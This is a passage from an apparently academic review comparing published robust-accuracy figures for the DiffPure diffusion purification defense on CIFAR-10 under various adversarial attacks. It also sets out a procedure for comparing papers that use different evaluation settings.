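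This calculation needs results for each image. Two papers that both use "512 randomly sampled images" may have tested different ones, and even when the images are the same, overall percentages give only the difference $b-c$, not $b$ and $c$ separately. That difference is occasionally enough. On their 510 images, Du and colleagues found that robust accuracy was 50.39% under Lee and Kim's surrogate process and 43.53% under PGD with exact gradients, a difference of 35 images. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large unless the attacks disagreed on over 320 of the 510 images.

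### Published figures for DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), compared it with adversarial training, and concluded that it largely outperformed earlier defenses. Later papers have attacked it many times on CIFAR-10 at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Every row below uses a noise level of $t^*$ = 100 out of 1,000 steps. The classifiers are WideResNets of two sizes. "Iterations" means attack steps, and "EOT" is the number of runs averaged for each gradient.

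| Source | Attack | Gradient | EOT × iterations | Classifier | Images and counting | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Purifier ignored | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 512, mean of 5 repeats | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 20 × 200 | 28-10 | 512, mean of 5 repeats | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 × 100 | 70-16 | 512, mean of repeats | 71.29% |
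| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 512, mean of repeats | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 512, mean of 5 repeats | 63.60% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffAttack | Adjoint | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 510, re-test with 1 or 50 runs | 55.49% or 61.57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradient attack | Exact | Too few | 70-16 | Not listed | 53.52% |
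| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate process | 20 × 200 | 70-16 | 512, mean of 5 repeats | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | Adjoint | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 512 stated, counted during attack | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate process | 20 × 200 | 28-10 | 512, mean of 5 repeats | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 20 × 200 | 70-16 | 512, mean of 3 repeats | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD | Exact | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 510, re-test with 1 or 50 runs | 45.69% or 42.75% |
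| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | Adjoint | 20 × 100 | 70-16 | 512 stated, counted during attack | 45.31% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD | Exact | 20 × 100 | 28-10 | 510, re-test with 1 or 50 runs | 43.53% or 41.76% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD on a five-step DDIM version | Exact | 20 × 200 | 70-16 | 512, mean of 3 repeats | 42.2% |

The figures for Nie and colleagues and for Chen and colleagues (2023) are taken from later papers that quote them. The gradient and the counting rule for DiffAttack are taken from Du and colleagues' description. Lee and Kim average over repeated attacks, as do Li and colleagues, but neither group says how many times they purified each finished image, so their figures are probably for one purification run per image.

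### Why the figures differ

Most of the range from 81% to 42% comes from how the attacks compute gradients. Lee and Kim found a 27.5-point drop between the adjoint method and the surrogate process on the same images with the smaller classifier, which is far too large to be sampling error.

The gap between the two adjoint results for that classifier is smaller, at 3.7 points. Lee and Kim call their 74.38% the reported accuracy with the adjoint method, but the figure in the original paper is 70.64%. Their test used PGD instead of AutoAttack, and a gap this small could also come from testing on different images.

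Lee and Kim tested their attack on DiffPure with two classifiers. It reduced robust accuracy to 46.84% with the smaller one, the figure they emphasize, and to 51.13% with the larger, WideResNet-70-16. Li and colleagues correctly quote the 51.13% in their paper on the purifier ADBM. They don't name the classifier in their table, but the other figure they quote, 71.29% from the original evaluation, is also for WideResNet-70-16.

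Li and colleagues measured 45.83% with exact gradients. Comparing this with the surrogate process's 46.84%, which comes from a different classifier, would wrongly suggest that exact gradients gain only one point. With the same classifier, the gain is 5.3 points. That is still within the ±6.1-point margin for separate samples, so these two papers alone don't settle whether exact gradients are stronger. Du and colleagues' comparison on shared images also favors exact gradients, with a gain of 6.9 points.

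The re-test of the surrogate attack used the shortened purifier, whose clean accuracy is 80.00%, compared with 88.82% for the full one. Among images classified correctly before the attack, the attack success rate is 37.0% for the surrogate attack and 51.0% for the exact attack, so the gap is 14 points instead of 6.9. Neither gap isolates the gradient's effect, because the two attacks faced different versions of the defense.

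An attack that uses exact gradients can still overestimate robustness if it is too weak in other ways. Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 53.52%. Li and colleagues attacked the same classifier and measured a robust accuracy 7.7 points lower. They attribute the higher figure to too few iterations or EOT samples.

The ADBM paper also contains two figures for DiffPure. The 45.83% is for the original sampler with 100 denoising steps. The 42.2% in its main comparison is for a five-step DDIM sampler, which Li and colleagues chose partly to save computation. Switching samplers changes the defense, not the attack. The faster version also has a higher clean accuracy, about 92.5% instead of 90.5%, so the gap between the two figures grows from 3.6 points to 5.0 when only images classified correctly before the attack are counted.

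DiffAttack's 46.88% is nearly identical to Lee and Kim's 46.84%, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Lucky successes during the attack or sampling error could explain why the one-run re-test gave 55.49%. The two tests differ by only 8.6 points, and the margin of error for that difference is about ±13 points if the original test used 64 images.

With the smaller classifier and one fresh run per image, the lowest accuracy in the table is 43.53%. Allowing for sampling error, that attack would leave DiffPure with an accuracy between 39% and 48% on the full test set. A stricter counting rule gives a much lower accuracy, such as the 22.66% that DiffHammer left under the worst-of-ten rule.

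Newer purifiers are hard to add to this table. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which adjusts the amount of noise to each image, uses 200 PGD iterations on CIFAR-10 but computes gradients through a surrogate process. *MANI-Pure* (2025) runs PGD for only ten iterations with ten EOT samples, or 100 gradients per image, while Li and colleagues computed 4,000. The lighter attack may be enough to compare versions of one purifier, but its result can't be compared with the 45.83% figure until someone repeats the test with the heavier attack.

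### Why a transfer rate belongs in another table

In the transfer benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, plain averaging over four surrogate classifiers succeeded on 20.6% of images against DiffPure. This result isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the test used ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255, and an attacker with no access to the defense. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 79.4%, which would rank near the top of the table, just below BPDA. DiffPure looks far better in this test, even though the budget is twice as large as in the table, because the attacker knew much less.

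With OPS instead of plain averaging, the converted figure would be 11% for the same defense and budget.

Li and colleagues tested the five-step version of DiffPure against both transfer and white-box attacks, using the same dataset, budget and classifier. The defended classifier was 92.51% accurate on clean images and 90.16% accurate on adversarial examples built against the undefended classifier. Its accuracy also stayed above 90% under three attacks that query the defense without gradients, but fell to 42.2% under the white-box attack. The 48-point difference between the transfer and white-box results comes from what the attacker knows and how the attack uses it, and no formula can convert one result into the other.

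### Can purification and adversarial training share one scale?

Whether purification or adversarial training appears more robust can depend on the attack, as Lee and Kim's ℓ∞ results showed. The 2024 paper on AGDM, another diffusion purifier, reports the same. The table below compares Lee and Kim's own purifier, which uses gradual noise, with the best of three adversarially trained networks of similar size. The budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

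| Attack used for the score | Trained, ℓ∞ | Purifier, ℓ∞ | Trained, ℓ2 | Purifier, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD for both | 66.01% | 55.82% | 86.14% | 83.59% |
| AutoAttack for both | 63.38% | 70.47% | 78.80% | 86.48% |
| The lower score for each defense | 63.38% | 55.82% | 78.80% | 83.59% |

Adversarial training ranks first when the attack is PGD, and purification ranks first when it is AutoAttack, under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If each defense is judged by the lower of its two scores, adversarial training ranks first under ℓ∞ and purification ranks first under ℓ2.

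The simplest policy is to use the same attack on every defense. Dou and colleagues did this to compare purifiers with adversarial training, but the attack's errors can differ greatly between these two types of defense. A shared attack works better for comparing defenses of the same type, where its errors are likely to be similar.

Li and colleagues instead use the strongest known attack for each type of defense: AutoAttack for adversarially trained networks and PGD with EOT for purifiers. This gives tighter upper bounds, but it requires deciding which attack is strongest, and that changes as research continues. The robustness of purifiers is especially likely to be overestimated, because attacks on them are still improving. Under ℓ2, for example, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% for DiffPure through a surrogate process, slightly above the best adversarially trained network's 78.80%. With exact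 gradients, Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with one run, although their noise level may have been different. The purifier with gradual noise leads by less than five points under ℓ2, and Lee and Kim attacked it only through surrogate processes, so its lead may also disappear under exact gradients.

The remaining option is to apply AutoAttack's counting rule to a wider set of attacks, so nobody has to judge in advance which attack suits which defense. Readers who have only the published totals can at best take the lowest score for each defense, as in the last row of the table, and the true worst case could be lower.

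Taking the worst case over several attacks can also overstate the success rate against a random defense, because each attack gives the defense another chance to err at random. Suppose a defense errs on 10% of runs whatever the attacker does. Five useless attacks, tested once each, would have a 41% chance of producing at least one error. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the most damaging version of each image on one set of runs and scoring it on a separate set. Deterministic defenses such as adversarial training need no such correction, so omitting it would favor them over random purification defenses.

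The worst case with a separate re-test is the most defensible of the three policies for ranking the two types of defense, as long as the set includes a strong attack on each. It also requires the most computation. When nobody has done the full test, the lowest published score for each type is a reasonable substitute.

Comparing a purifier with an adversarially trained network gives stronger evidence when the purifier scores lower. Later attacks have hardly changed AutoAttack's scores for adversarially trained networks, so their true robust accuracy is probably close to those scores. If the upper bound on a purifier's robust accuracy is well below them, as it is under ℓ∞, the purifier is very likely less robust. If the upper bound is higher, the result may only mean that nobody has attacked the purifier well enough yet.

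The ranking also depends on whether the attack matches the one used in training. Li and colleagues tested four networks adversarially trained for ℓ∞, along with DiffPure and their own purifier ADBM, which fine-tunes the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones. They used perturbation budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 12 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2.

| Norm of the attack | Best of the four trained networks | DiffPure, five steps | ADBM |
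|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 70.72% | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| ℓ1 | 12.06% | 44.3% | 49.6% |
| ℓ2 | 32.29% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

On all four datasets in the study, adversarial training did better against ℓ∞ attacks, and ADBM did better by at least ten points against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. This is good evidence that purification depends less than adversarial training on knowing the attacker's norm in advance. It doesn't show that purification beats adversarial training under ℓ2 in general, because none of the adversarially trained networks was trained for ℓ2.

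Li and colleagues also average accuracy across the three norms, which gives 53.5% for ADBM and 36.2% for the best of the trained networks. This average corresponds to an attacker who picks a norm at random. An attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image would reduce accuracy to at most 47.7% for ADBM and at most 12.06% for any of the trained networks.

Lee and Kim tested the same adversarially trained networks with and without a diffusion purifier in front of them, which avoids choosing between the two types of defense. One network had 69.03% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the purifier lowered this to 58.24% with the usual amount of noise and to 52.97% with $t^*$ = 200. Another network fell from 55.32% to 54.02% and 51.52%. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack on the bare networks, but AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of such networks by only three or four more points, which is too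 little to explain the first network's drops of 11 and 16 points. For these networks and this budget, adding purification did harm or, at best, didn't help.

### A procedure for comparing two papers

A reader can first check whether both papers used the same threat model, then check whether they tested the same defense, and only then compare the attacks. The threat model comes first because if it differs, the later checks are pointless.

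| Difference between the papers | What to do |
|---|---|
| Dataset, norm or perturbation budget | Do not compare the scores |
| White-box attack in one, transfer or query attack in the other | Do not compare the scores |
| Any wrong label in one, a chosen wrong label in the other | Do not compare the scores |
| Noise level, sampler or number of purification steps | Treat them as different defenses |
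| Classifier behind the purifier | Rerun with a common classifier |
| Type of gradient, EOT samples or attack iterations | Rerun the weaker attack at the stronger setting |
| Success counted during the attack | Re-test the saved images on fresh runs |
| One run, average, majority vote or worst of N | Convert if the paper gives the number of errors for each image, otherwise re-test |
| ASR over all images | Convert with $R = 1 - \mathrm{ASR}$ |
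| ASR over initially correct images | Convert with $R = C(1 - \mathrm{ASR})$, using $C$ from the same test |
| Different test images | Compare, but allow for both sampling errors |

Some one-way conclusions are still possible where the table rules out a direct comparison. An adversarial example within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so robust accuracy measured at the smaller budget is an upper bound at the larger one. A white-box attacker could also use any example that a transfer attacker found, so if a transfer attack leaves 30% robust accuracy, white-box robust accuracy at the same budget is at most 30%, apart from sampling error.

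The conversions work only if papers report enough detail. For a purification defense, a complete report would include:

- the dataset, norm, budget, and whether the attack was targeted;
- the classifier, noise level, sampler and number of purification steps;
- the attack, its loss and step size, the type of gradient, the number of EOT samples and the number of iterations;
- which version of each attacked image the authors saved, and whether they re-tested it with new random numbers;
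- the index of every test image, with the number of correct labels in a stated number of runs before and after the attack.

The counts for each image are the most useful item and the one most often missing. A reader can use them to calculate robust accuracy, either kind of ASR, the score under any counting rule that the number of runs supports, and the margin for a comparison on shared images.

If papers also published their attacked images, other researchers would often not need to rerun the attack. Du and colleagues needed about 18 minutes per image to attack DiffPure, or nine days for one experiment. At that speed, shrinking the margin of error to ±2 points would take about 2,400 images and a month of computation. The 510 attacked images fit in a file of about six megabytes at full numerical precision. Anyone with the same purifier could re-test them under a different counting rule or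 use them as a starting point for a stronger attack.
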